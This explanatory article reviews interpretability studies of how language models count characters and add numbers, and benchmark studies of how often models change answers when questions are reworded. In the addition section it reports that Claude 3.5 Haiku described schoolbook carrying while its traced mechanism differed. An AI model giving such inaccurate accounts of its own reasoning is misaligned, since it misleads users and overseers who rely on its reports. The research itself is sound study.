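The line break helps with the averaging problem by giving every head a fixed starting point, but one head isn't enough. The combined output of five heads in the first layer accounted for 93% of the variation in the true count, and that of 11 heads in the first two layers for 97%.

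Haiku represents the character count as a point on a twisting curve, where neighbouring counts lie close together. To test whether the model uses this curve, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the part of its internal state that represented 42 characters with the part for other counts. This changed whether Haiku started a new line, which shows that the stored count affects what it writes.

The count is approximate. Classifiers that the researchers trained to read it from the early layers were typically off by about 5 characters. An error that size would make a poor answer to "How many characters are in this line?", but Haiku still learned to break lines in the right places by the third line of a text, at every width from 15 to 150 characters. An error of a few characters probably makes no difference when the next word clearly fits or clearly doesn't.

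The experiment also doesn't show that Haiku could use this count to answer a question about the line. Allen-Zhu and Li's models could recite a biography without being able to answer questions about it, and a count that helps to place line breaks may be just as hard to use in answering a question. A later project, *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, tested open models on the same line-breaking task and found that size alone did not determine which ones did well.

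### Writing the items out

People usually count by adding one for each item. In *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024), Zhang, Cao and You point out that a transformer can't repeat this step indefinitely, because it has a fixed number of layers. *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers* (2023) puts the limit at about one step per layer. A network that counted one item in each layer would run out of layers on a long enough list.

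Writing out the steps removes this limit. If the model writes "1 egg, 2 eggs, 3 eggs", each number becomes part of the text it reads before writing the next one. It goes through all its layers again for each egg and only has to add one to the last number, so the vector at the final position no longer has to take in the whole list at once. Zhang, Cao and You show that a model can count perfectly this way under ideal conditions.

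When Yehudai and colleagues prompted Gemma 2 to count step by step, its accuracy still fell sharply as lists got longer. It lost its place in the list, added items that weren't there, or wrote as though it had run a computer program when it hadn't.

### Three accounts of how models add

Adding 36 and 59 requires no such record, because the question contains both numbers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds them. Their method, from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, replaces parts of the network with a more readable approximation made of *features*. Each feature becomes active for something a person can often recognise, such as a number ending in 9.

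Haiku added 36 and 59 along two paths at once. In the first, features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 led to a feature for sums near 92. In the second, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 led to a feature for sums ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92 is 95, the correct answer. The first path can be off by a few units because the second supplies the last digit.

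When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, as taught in schools. They found no sign of this method in their tracing. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and that it learned to do addition through a separate process.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studmies individual neurons in four open models and finds a "bag of heuristics", a collection of simple rules. In its main example, 226 − 68 = 158, one neuron is active when the result lies between 150 and 180, and it makes every answer in that range more likely. Other neurons respond to patterns in the digits or to the remainder after division. Each neuron makes many answers more likely, and the model produces the correct one because more neurons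 promote it than any other answer.

A language model could add 36 and 59 by combining simple rules. In an invented example, one neuron boosts answers from 90 to 110, another boosts answers from 80 to 99, and a third boosts answers ending in 5, so 95 is the only answer that all three boost. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons in each middle and later layer of Llama 3 8B were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic. Their program matched 91% of these neurons to at least one simple rule.

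Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, give a more unified account based on three mid-sized models. They found that the models represent numbers on a helix, a curve that circles as it rises. To add two numbers, a model combines their positions on the helix, much like turning the hand of a clock.

Adding angles on a clock with ten positions gives the last digit of a sum. Each step is 36 degrees, so a number ending in 6 sits at 216 degrees and one ending in 9 at 324. Together they make 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position for 5. The full turn doesn't change the position, so finding the last digit doesn't require carrying a 1. On a clock with a hundred positions, 36 and 59 add to 95 in the same way. In general, on a clock with T positions, the number a has the angle 360 × a/T, and adding the angles for a and b gives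 the angle for a + b.

Other experiments support parts of this account. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports that when a model reaches the equals sign in a sum such as "412 + 305 =", its internal states are arranged in a circle by the hundreds digit of the answer. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes separate groups of components for different digits of the answer and tests each group by intervening on it.

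In all three main accounts, models assemble the answer from several partial results. None of the studies found a procedure that works from right to left and carries. The last digit appears in each account, as a feature in Haiku, a rule about remainders in Llama, and a position on a clock. The accounts differ on how much of the rest one principle explains. Nikankin and colleagues think repeating patterns like those of a clock are only part of a more complicated mechanism.

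Some of this disagreement may come from describing the same thing in different ways. Gurnee and colleagues could describe Haiku's count of characters either as ten separate features, each active over a range of counts, or as a single curve through them. A set of rules about last digits might likewise be another description of a clock. Nikankin's team and Kantamneni and Tegmark both studied the open models GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so differences between models can't fully explain why their accounts differ. Haiku, however, may add in another way. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the questions they try.

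### "36 + 59", "thirty-six plus fifty-nine" and a story

A model could be good at one way of writing a sum and bad at another if it had a separate procedure for each. If it used the same procedure for every wording, the cause of such a difference would have to lie outside that procedure.

Lindsey and colleagues found clear evidence that Haiku uses the same addition feature in different contexts. The feature that handles "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" was also active in text that contained no sum. In one list of scientific references, Haiku had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, Haiku predicted 1998, as expected if it was using the feature to add. They could not explain how the model had recognised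 that the reference called for addition.

When a language model solves a word problem, recognising the operation seems to be a separate stage from calculating the answer. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) examined addition problems in Llama 3 8B in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* They found that layers 13 and 14 identify the operation, layers 15 and 16 bring in the numbers, and layer 18 begins the calculation. The first stage produces much the same internal representation for differently worded versions of a problem.

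*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) compared arithmetic written as bare expressions, lines of Python code and short stories in three Llama models. The format strongly affected multiplication.

| Model | Bare symbols | Python code | Story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 21.0% | 73.3% | 48.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.0% | 90.3% | 49.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.4% | 96.9% | 65.3% |

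Putting a problem into words doesn't always make it harder for a language model. The smallest model solved more than twice as many multiplication problems when they were written as stories than when they were written in symbols alone. Every model found code the easiest format.

The researchers then identified the neurons that mattered most in each format and selected those common to all three formats. Switching off only these shared neurons badly damaged Llama 3 8B's arithmetic, while switching off the same number of random neurons had little effect. When the researchers left the shared neurons on and switched off the others in the later layers, the model could still do almost all its addition and subtraction.

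The last test used problems that the model had solved as a story or as code but got wrong in bare symbols. Copying the activity of the shared neurons from the successful attempt into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% of those in multiplication. Copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none.

Naganna and colleagues conclude that the errors occurred because one shared set of neurons was in the wrong state, not because the formats used separate procedures. The experiments show that the formats share the last part of the calculation. But the model had already worked out the answer in the successful attempt, so the activity copied from it may simply have carried the answer across. The researchers also didn't alter attention or the earlier layers, so they can't say why one wording put the neurons in the right state and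 another didn't.

The gap is larger when numbers are written as words. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 open models the same 2,000 addition and subtraction problems in digits and in words. For each format, they found the 1% of neurons that contributed most to the answer, which they call its *circuit*. The overlap in the table is the number of neurons in both circuits divided by the number in at least one.

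| Format | Example | Median accuracy | Overlap with digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 44 + 22 = | 87.4% | |
| English | forty-four plus twenty-two equals | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish | cuarenta y cuatro más veintidós es igual a | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian | quarantaquattro più ventidue fa | 6.8% | 0.069 |

An overlap of 0.145 means that the digit and English circuits share about a quarter of their neurons. Two random sets of the same size would share about 1%, so the circuits are clearly related, but most of their neurons differ. Models with more overlap also tended to do better on the English problems.

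De Varda and colleagues tested whether the digit circuit helps with number words by giving each model a problem with the plus and minus signs swapped. As the model read the end of the problem, they set the digit circuit's neurons to their values from the original version. The more this pushed the model back towards its original answer, the more likely that answer was to be correct. The pattern held in 35 of the 38 combinations of model and format that they could test. When a model barely used the digit circuit, its answer was almost always wrong, and when it did use the circuit, it still made mistakes, though fewer.

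These low scores don't apply to the chatbots people use, because the models tested had 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, had no training as assistants, and had to answer immediately after one solved example. In 2023, McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-4 on three-digit multiplication and found a gap of only 7 points between digits and words.

There is also evidence of separate routes before the calculation starts. Naganna and colleagues cite an experiment in which the part of attention that carries the numbers of a bare sum to the final position did not work for stories or code. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) looked for one circuit that works out the structure of both sentences and arithmetic expressions. The circuit for one did not work for the other, and the circuit for the structure of an expression could not fully do the arithmetic.

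A model seems to use some of the same neurons to calculate 36 + 59 whether the problem is written in digits, in words or as a story, but the information reaches those neurons by partly different routes. Digits have an advantage in the Llama models, which read any whole number below 1,000 as one token, while "thirty-six" probably takes several. With a story, the model also has to work out which operation to use. A model that can add 36 and 59 can therefore still give a wrong answer if, for one wording, the right numbers or the right operation don't reach the neurons that add.

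### Written working, calculators and code

A model can calculate differently when it writes out its working than when it answers immediately. Haiku's account of carrying the 1 was a poor description of how it had reached 95, but if a model writes the same steps before it answers, they can become its actual method, because it reads 6 + 9 = 15 before it adds the tens. De Varda and colleagues' results also suggest that having the model rewrite "thirty-six plus fifty-nine" in digits before it calculates might help, though they didn't test this.

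According to *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations*, OpenAI's o1-preview correctly counted the r's in "strawberry" in late 2024 by breaking up the word and checking its answer, which took about 22 seconds.

Yehudai and colleagues recommend leaving exact counting to computer code. The Python command `"strawberry".count("r")` returns 3 because Python works with letters, and `len(eggs)` gives the exact length of a list called `eggs`, however long it is. But if the model has to copy the list into the program first, it can still omit an item.

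A calculator prevents arithmetic mistakes, but it doesn't stop a model from choosing the wrong calculation. In the problem where Alice has 5 apples, 3 more than Bob, a model that takes "more" as an instruction to add will enter 5 + 3 and get 8. A model may also use the calculator for "36 + 59" but not for the same sum in a story, so the two wordings can still get different answers.

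## How often current models change their answer when a question is reworded

When a model adds 36 and 59, the right numbers may reach the neurons that do the addition under one wording of the problem but not another. To measure how often such differences change the final answer, researchers ask a model each question in several wordings and compare its replies. The same replies can look reliable or erratic depending on the measure used.

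### Measuring agreement

Suppose a model answers 10 questions, each in 5 wordings, and gets 40 of the 50 answers right. All ten errors might fall on two questions, which the model gets wrong however anyone puts them. Or one error might fall on each question, so that every question has a wording that fails. Average accuracy is 80% either way, but other measures separate the two cases. For N questions with k wordings each:

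- Average accuracy = correct answers ÷ (N × k)
- Right in every wording = questions with k correct answers ÷ N
- Right in at least one wording = questions with one or more correct answers ÷ N
- Agreement between pairs = pairs of wordings that get the same answer ÷ all pairs, where each question has k(k − 1)/2 pairs

Five wordings of a question make ten pairs. If four wordings get the correct answer and one gets a wrong answer, the answers match in six of the ten pairs, so the agreement is 60%.

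| Where the ten errors fall | Right in every wording | Right in at least one | Agreement between pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five wordings of two questions | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Two wordings of five questions | 50% | 100% | 70% |
| One wording of each question | 0% | 100% | 60% |

The last column assumes that a model repeats the same wrong answer when it gets a question wrong more than once. In the bottom row, all five wordings could still have an accuracy of 80%, if the model gets two questions wrong with each. Comparing only their accuracy would then show no difference.

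The share of questions a model gets right in every wording tends to fall as researchers add wordings, even though the model is the same. A model with an independent 95% chance of success on each wording would get all 5 wordings right 77% of the time, but all 10 right only 60% of the time. Measuring agreement between pairs of wordings avoids this problem.

Tests of this sort are older than chatbots. Faghih and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which W. C. Gan and H. T. Ng found large drops in accuracy on reworded reading questions. They credit CheckList, a 2020 testing method, with formalising the principle that an answer should stay the same after any change to the question that keeps its meaning. Elazar and colleagues' 2021 study used ParaRel, a collection of reworded facts, to measure how often a model's answers agreed across pairs of wordings.

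### Thirteen models and four sets of questions

In their 2026 study, Faghih and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini paraphrase questions from SimpleQA (short factual questions), TruthfulQA (questions that tempt people to repeat common falsehoods), GSM8K (grade-school maths problems) and MATH-500 (harder maths problems). The model followed hints such as reordering the clauses, switching between active and passive, or adopting a casual tone. The researchers dropped any paraphrase that shared 80% or more of its words with the original.

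The table shows how often the verdict on a question's original wording differed from the most common verdict on its paraphrases. For factual questions, the verdict could be correct, incorrect or not attempted.

| Model | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 21.8% | 16.5% | 12.7% | 17.2% |
| GPT-4o | 19.1% | 16.4% | 2.9% | 9.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.9% | 9.1% | 3.1% | 4.9% |
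| Llama 3 8B | 15.7% | 17.2% | 13.7% | 12.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 15.0% | 13.7% | 4.1% | 6.2% |
| Qwen 3 32B, reasoning first | 20.5% | 9.5% | 3.1% | 2.1% |

GPT-4.1's accuracy on SimpleQA was 38.3% with the original wordings and 38.4% when each question was scored by its most common verdict across rewordings. The verdict changed on about 145 of the 1,040 questions. About 45 went from correct to wrong or unanswered, 46 went the other way, and the other 54 switched between a wrong answer and no answer. Accuracy barely changed because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out and the other 54 switches could not affect it.

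A model can also look consistent by declining to answer. Qwen 2.5 7B changed its verdict on only 1.8% of the SimpleQA questions, the lowest rate of any model, but it declined to answer 97% of them and got 0.4% right. Rewording made some models decline more often. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave no answer to 54% of the original questions and 65% of the paraphrases.

Comparing verdicts misses a change from one wrong answer to another. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on GSM8K, the chance that two randomly chosen wordings got different verdicts was 16%, and the chance that they got different numbers was 24%. For GPT-4.1, which made fewer errors, the figures were 8% and 10%. (The researchers calculated this chance as 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of each verdict. With four correct answers and one wrong, it is 1 − 0.8² − 0.2² = 0.32, not 0.4, because the formula allows the same wording to come up twice.)

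The next table gives TruthfulQA results for answers that were right in every wording and in at least one.

| Model | Original wording | Every wording | At least one wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.3% | 29.8% | 69.0% |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 40.2% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | 58.5% | 85.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 28.8% | 13.1% | 51.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 65.2% | 44.1% | 75.5% |
| Qwen 3 32B, reasoning first | 81.8% | 69.8% | 87.6% |

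GPT-4.1 answered 25.0% of SimpleQA questions correctly in every wording and 49.2% correctly in at least one. The paper gives conflicting figures for the share of maths problems answered correctly in every wording. For GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, one table gives 70.0% and another gives 87.2%.

Faghih and colleagues take the last column as a measure of the knowledge stored in a model, including knowledge it can't always retrieve. They argue that a model is very unlikely to get an answer right by luck when it has to write the answer itself. This is convincing when the answer is a city, because thousands of names are possible, but less convincing when a question has only two or three plausible answers, because asking it in several wordings gives the model several chances to be right by luck.

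They also argue that the models hadn't simply memorised the test questions. A model that had would do worse on paraphrases and have no reason to do better on any of them, but these models often failed on the original and succeeded on a paraphrase. However, all 13 models' average accuracy was 3 to 6 points lower on reworded GSM8K problems, so memorised wordings could still explain part of the drop.

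Bad paraphrases could also explain some of the inconsistency. Human reviewers agreed with the automatic checks on only 92.4% of the GSM8K pairs, the lowest figure for the four sets. Stricter filtering raised this to about 97.7%. Counting only the paraphrases that GPT-5 also accepted lowered the rate of changed verdicts from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1 mini, but only from 13.7% to 13.1% for Llama 3 8B. Bad paraphrases therefore caused perhaps a third to a half of the two GPT-4.1 models' apparent inconsistency on school maths.

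Larger Qwen 3 models were generally more consistent, and reasoning before answering usually helped. On SimpleQA, however, reasoning raised the 32-billion-parameter model's rate of changed verdicts from 15.0% to 20.5%. A model can check a calculation by working through it again, but it can't work out a name or date that it fails to recall.

### School science and microscope slides

*LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) tested two models with 7 billion parameters each on ARC, a collection of multiple-choice questions about school science. Each model answered about 300 questions from ARC's easy set and 300 from its harder one. Each model reworded the questions for the other, and the answer options stayed the same.

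| Model | Questions | Original | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Easy | 90% | 84% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Harder | 89% | 83% |
| Mistral 7B | Easy | 84% | 74% |
| Mistral 7B | Harder | 75% | 69% |

These losses are larger than most of those Faghih and colleagues found, but the paraphrases were less reliable. A program checked that each paraphrase was long enough and differed from the original, but it did not compare their meanings. Navarro Carranza looked through the paraphrases and found that some added or left out information. But the program restored the original question whenever a paraphrase kept failing its checks, which would have made the losses look smaller.

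Accuracy can also stay the same while answers change. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Language Adds, and at What Cost*, tested four systems on multiple-choice questions in pathology, the diagnosis of disease from tissue. The systems included SlideChat, an assistant trained on microscope slides, and a text-only version of Qwen 3. Paraphrasing the questions had no measurable effect on any system's accuracy, but it changed 8% to 23% of the answers.

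The steady average doesn't help a patient whose diagnosis depends on one of the changed answers. Zhang and colleagues consider models this unstable unfit for clinical use, where the same case must get the same diagnosis. Their conclusion depends on the paraphrases being equivalent, as they say they are.

Giving the same answer to every wording wouldn't have made SlideChat safe either. It answered 74.8% of one set of questions correctly when shown the slide of the patient's tissue and 74.4% without it. It had learned regularities in its training questions, and a system like that could answer consistently without using the slide.

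### Changing the instructions instead of the question

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the sensitivity found in earlier studies came from how those studies scored answers. They tested seven models on six question sets, using 12 templates for each. A *template* is the text around a question, such as the instructions, the option labels and the required reply format. The wording of the questions themselves did not change. One template for SimpleQA began "Showcase your insight by addressing the upcoming question."

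Many studies of multiple-choice questions use *likelihood scoring*, which checks which option the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the prompt, instead of reading a reply. This can give misleading results if a template asks for a reply such as "I have chosen option B", because the most probable next word is then "I" and the probabilities of the letters may mean little.

With likelihood scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 9B on the harder ARC questions ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 28 points. When another language model graded Gemma's written answers against the correct ones, the standard deviation was half a point. With this grading, the average correlation between rankings of the four open models under different templates also rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the same order every time.

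Rigid matching causes similar trouble with written answers. One common method scores a reply by the words it shares with the expected answer. If the expected answer is "50 years" and a model writes "Fifty years", only one of the two words matches, so a correct reply scores 0.5. But matching programs can be more flexible. For maths problems, Hua and colleagues used one that recognised equivalent expressions, and its results were as stable as the language model's.

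Newer models have the same problem, though the typical effect is small. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) covers eight cybersecurity tests and ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Switching between likelihood scoring and written answers moved a model's score by as much as 40.9 points, but the median change was 2.8. Changing how a program extracted the answer from a reply moved scores by up to 79.7 points, with a median of 1.3. One test cut off every reply at the first line break, so a Qwen model that started by reasoning never reached its answer. Fixing this raised its score by 85.9 points.

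The scoring argument is strong for claims about accuracy, but a small spread in accuracy doesn't mean individual answers are stable. GPT-4.1's accuracy on SimpleQA hardly changed, although 145 questions received different verdicts.

Hua and colleagues' human grading supports this objection. Three students graded a model's replies to 50 questions from each collection under all 12 templates. Only 73% of the questions got the same verdict under every template. The figure was 88% for SimpleQA and 52% for GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Rigid matching can't explain these changes, because people did the grading.

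With twelve templates, one differing verdict is enough to exclude a question from the 73%, so pairs of templates agreed more often than that on average. They agreed about 95% of the time if each of the other 27% of questions had a single differing verdict, and about 85% if the verdicts on each split six to six.

Hua and colleagues and Faghih and colleagues both tested GPT-4.1 mini on SimpleQA. When Hua and colleagues changed the instructions using different templates, 12% of the questions (six of 50) got mixed verdicts, compared with at least 14% when Faghih and colleagues paraphrased the questions. Six questions are far too few to tell whether changing the instructions matters less than changing the question.

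In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of several kinds of prompt change on models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They measured the share of versions of a question that produced the model's most common answer. If four out of five versions produced the same answer, the share would be 80%. These are their averages for questions with a correct answer.

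| Change | Share with the commonest answer |
|---|---|
| Near-synonyms for some words | 93.8% |
| Spelling mistakes | 93.8% |
| Reworded instructions | 93.8% |
| New layout | 87.3% |
| New labels for the options | 82.7% |
| Options in a different order | 48.5% |

Questions about opinions and values were less stable, with 88.8% for reworded instructions and 32.8% for reordered options.

The figures for reordered options are surprisingly low, since a model that picks the correct option in most orders must also give its most common answer in most orders. The scoring could be part of the reason. Kamal and colleagues explain how they converted new labels back to the original letters, but for reordered options they mention only keeping track of the correct one. If they compared letters instead of the options themselves, a model that always chose the correct option would seem to change its answer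 whenever that option moved.

Sensitivity to templates also varies with the kind of model. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 50 open models in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*. Sensitivity was lower in larger models and in those with extra training on instructions and replies. Solved examples in the prompt also reduced it. The study measured how combinations of words affected the probability of the correct answer option, rather than comparing final answers. Most of the important combinations changed in effect even when the answer stayed the same. Hua and colleagues distrust such probabilities, so it isn't clear how often these changes would alter a written answer.

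### Which results does the scoring argument affect?

Faghih and colleagues' results mostly avoid this problem because their grading method doesn't penalise a correct answer for its form. Four language models graded the factual answers, and the researchers accepted a verdict only if at least three agreed, including both GPT models. In maths, 0.25 and 1/4 counted as the same answer. Graders can still make mistakes, and a paraphrase that prompts a vaguer reply may be harder to grade.

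The ARC results are more open to doubt because the scoring program accepted only an exact letter, and Navarro Carranza suspects that this strict format caused some of the errors. But the format was the same before and after rewording, so strict scoring can explain the drop in scores only if rewording led the models to break the format more often.

The pathology questions were also multiple choice. Zhang and colleagues kept the options fixed when they paraphrased a question, so a change of labels can't have caused scoring errors. A misread reply could still count as a changed answer. Hua and colleagues never reworded a question, so their experiment doesn't directly test any of these three studies.

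### Ruling out other causes

A sound test requires checking that the wordings are equivalent, and GPT-4.1 mini's results on GSM8K show how much this can matter. Faulty paraphrases can cause a larger share of the apparent inconsistency in more reliable models. If a model changes its answer on 2% of questions and 2% of the paraphrases are faulty, the test provides little evidence about the model.

Researchers also have to separate the effect of wording from chance. Chatbots usually choose each token partly at random, so they may give two different answers to the same question. Faghih and colleagues avoided this by having the models always choose the most probable token. But users of commercial chatbots rarely have that setting, and some online services can give varying replies even with it.

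Researchers can separate the effect of rewording from ordinary variation by also asking the identical question as many times as there are paraphrases. If two replies to the same wording differ 6% of the time, and replies to two paraphrases differ 14% of the time, rewording adds about 8 percentage points.

In Safarzadeh and colleagues' database test, about half of GPT-4o mini's apparent gain from trying ten paraphrases came from the extra attempts, since ten attempts at the original wording also helped. Measuring the effect of rewording therefore requires a comparison with repeated attempts at the same wording.

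Finally, the grader has to accept a correct answer in any form. If the answer to the egg question is 24, then "24", "twenty-four" and "There are 24 eggs" should all count. But the grader shouldn't be so lenient that it accepts "24 boxes", or a reply that mentions 24 in its working and ends with 14.

Even a test with all these controls would depend on who wrote the paraphrases. Faghih and colleagues call their results a lower bound because real users phrase questions in more varied ways than GPT-4.1 mini, which wrote their paraphrases. But faulty paraphrases raise the measured inconsistency, so the figures may not be a lower bound. They also raise the concern that people who are less fluent or speak a different dialect may unfairly get worse answers, but their paraphrases don't test this because they are fluent.

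### The newest models

None of these studies tested the leading models of autumn 2026 on reworded questions. The strongest model that Faghih and colleagues tested, GPT-4.1, dates from April 2025. They used GPT-5 only to check paraphrases. Berriche and colleagues included more recent models but kept the questions the same and changed the scoring and the prompts around them.

Memon and colleagues came closest to measuring how often a current model changes its answer. They tested Claude Opus 5.5 on reworded database questions, and its accuracy barely changed. But the results for GPT-4.1 show that accuracy can stay steady while many answers change, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

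Results from the GPT family suggest that newer models change their answers less often, especially in maths. The rate fell more slowly on SimpleQA, from 21.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 13.9% for GPT-4.1. If that difference persists, current models are more likely to be inconsistent on obscure facts than on school arithmetic.

### Voting across rewordings

A system can ask the model the same question in several wordings and choose the most common answer. In the example with ten questions, this corrects every error if each question has one wrong answer, because the other four answers are right. It corrects none if all the errors fall on two questions, because all five answers to each are then wrong.

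On GSM8K, voting across wordings did better than a randomly chosen wording for all 13 models that Faghih and colleagues tested, by 2 to 5 percentage points. Compared with the original wording, voting usually did slightly worse, lowering accuracy in 39 of the 52 combinations of model and question set and raising it in 8. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 80.6% to 82.1%, while GPT-4.1 fell from 94.0% to 93.6%. The comparison with a random wording may matter more in practice, because users don't word their questions the way the editors of a maths test do.

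Voting can lower accuracy when a model is seldom right. GPT-4o averaged 17.4% accuracy across SimpleQA wordings, and voting lowered this to 16.3% because wrong answers and refusals outvoted some of its correct answers.

For factual questions, the researchers counted votes by whether each answer was right or wrong, which a working system can't do because it doesn't know which answers are correct. Voting on the answers themselves could do better. If two wordings get the right answer and three others get three different wrong ones, the right answer wins with two votes against one for each wrong answer, whereas it would lose three to two if all the wrong answers were counted together.

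Answering nine wordings of a question takes about nine times as much computation as answering one, and the system also has to write the paraphrases and check that they mean the same thing.

Disagreement across wordings can warn that a model's answer is wrong, but not reliably. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1's verdicts varied across wordings for 54% of the questions it got wrong in the original wording and 23% of those it got right. A system could pass questions with varying verdicts to a person. But on SimpleQA, GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts varied more when its original answer was right (79%) than when it was not (46%), so this warning would have flagged its correct answers more often than the others.

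Faghih and colleagues also tried a cheaper method, in which the model writes several paraphrases for itself and then gives one answer.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.2% → 12.3% | 39.5% → 68.2% | 51.3% → 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 50.2% | 10.6% → 8.0% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 18.4% | 25.5% → 18.9% | 53.6% → 62.7% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 2.7% → 4.0% | 48.3% → 76.3% | 49.0% → 19.7% |

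The paper reports an improvement for six of the seven models tested, counting only correct answers. But GPT-3.5 Turbo gave about nine more wrong answers for every additional right one, and Qwen 3 8B gave about twenty. The method seems to have made these models much more likely to guess. Only GPT-4.1 improved with almost no increase in wrong answers.

### Training for consistency

Developers can also train a model to agree with itself. Training normally reduces a single quantity, the model's error in predicting text. Consistency training adds another term:

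total = prediction error + λ × disagreement between paraphrases

The number λ sets how much the disagreement counts. Elazar and colleagues used this kind of penalty to make BERT more consistent, though it remained far from fully consistent. Unlike voting, such training doesn't make each question more expensive to answer, but developers need many reliable paraphrases and have to pay for the extra training.

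The penalty doesn't depend on whether an answer is right. If a model answers 14 to four wordings of "What is 2 times 12?" and 24 to a fifth, it can remove the disagreement by answering 14 every time. Its consistency then rises to 100%, but its accuracy on that question falls from 20% to zero. The other term in the formula may prevent this when the training text contains the right answer often enough. That term is less likely to help with rare facts, where models are already the least consistent.

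Consistent errors are also harder for users to notice, because someone who rewords a question and gets the same wrong answer could easily take it as confirmation.

Training on faulty pairs could also teach a model to ignore differences that matter, such as the difference between how many eggs are in two boxes and how many the boxes can hold.
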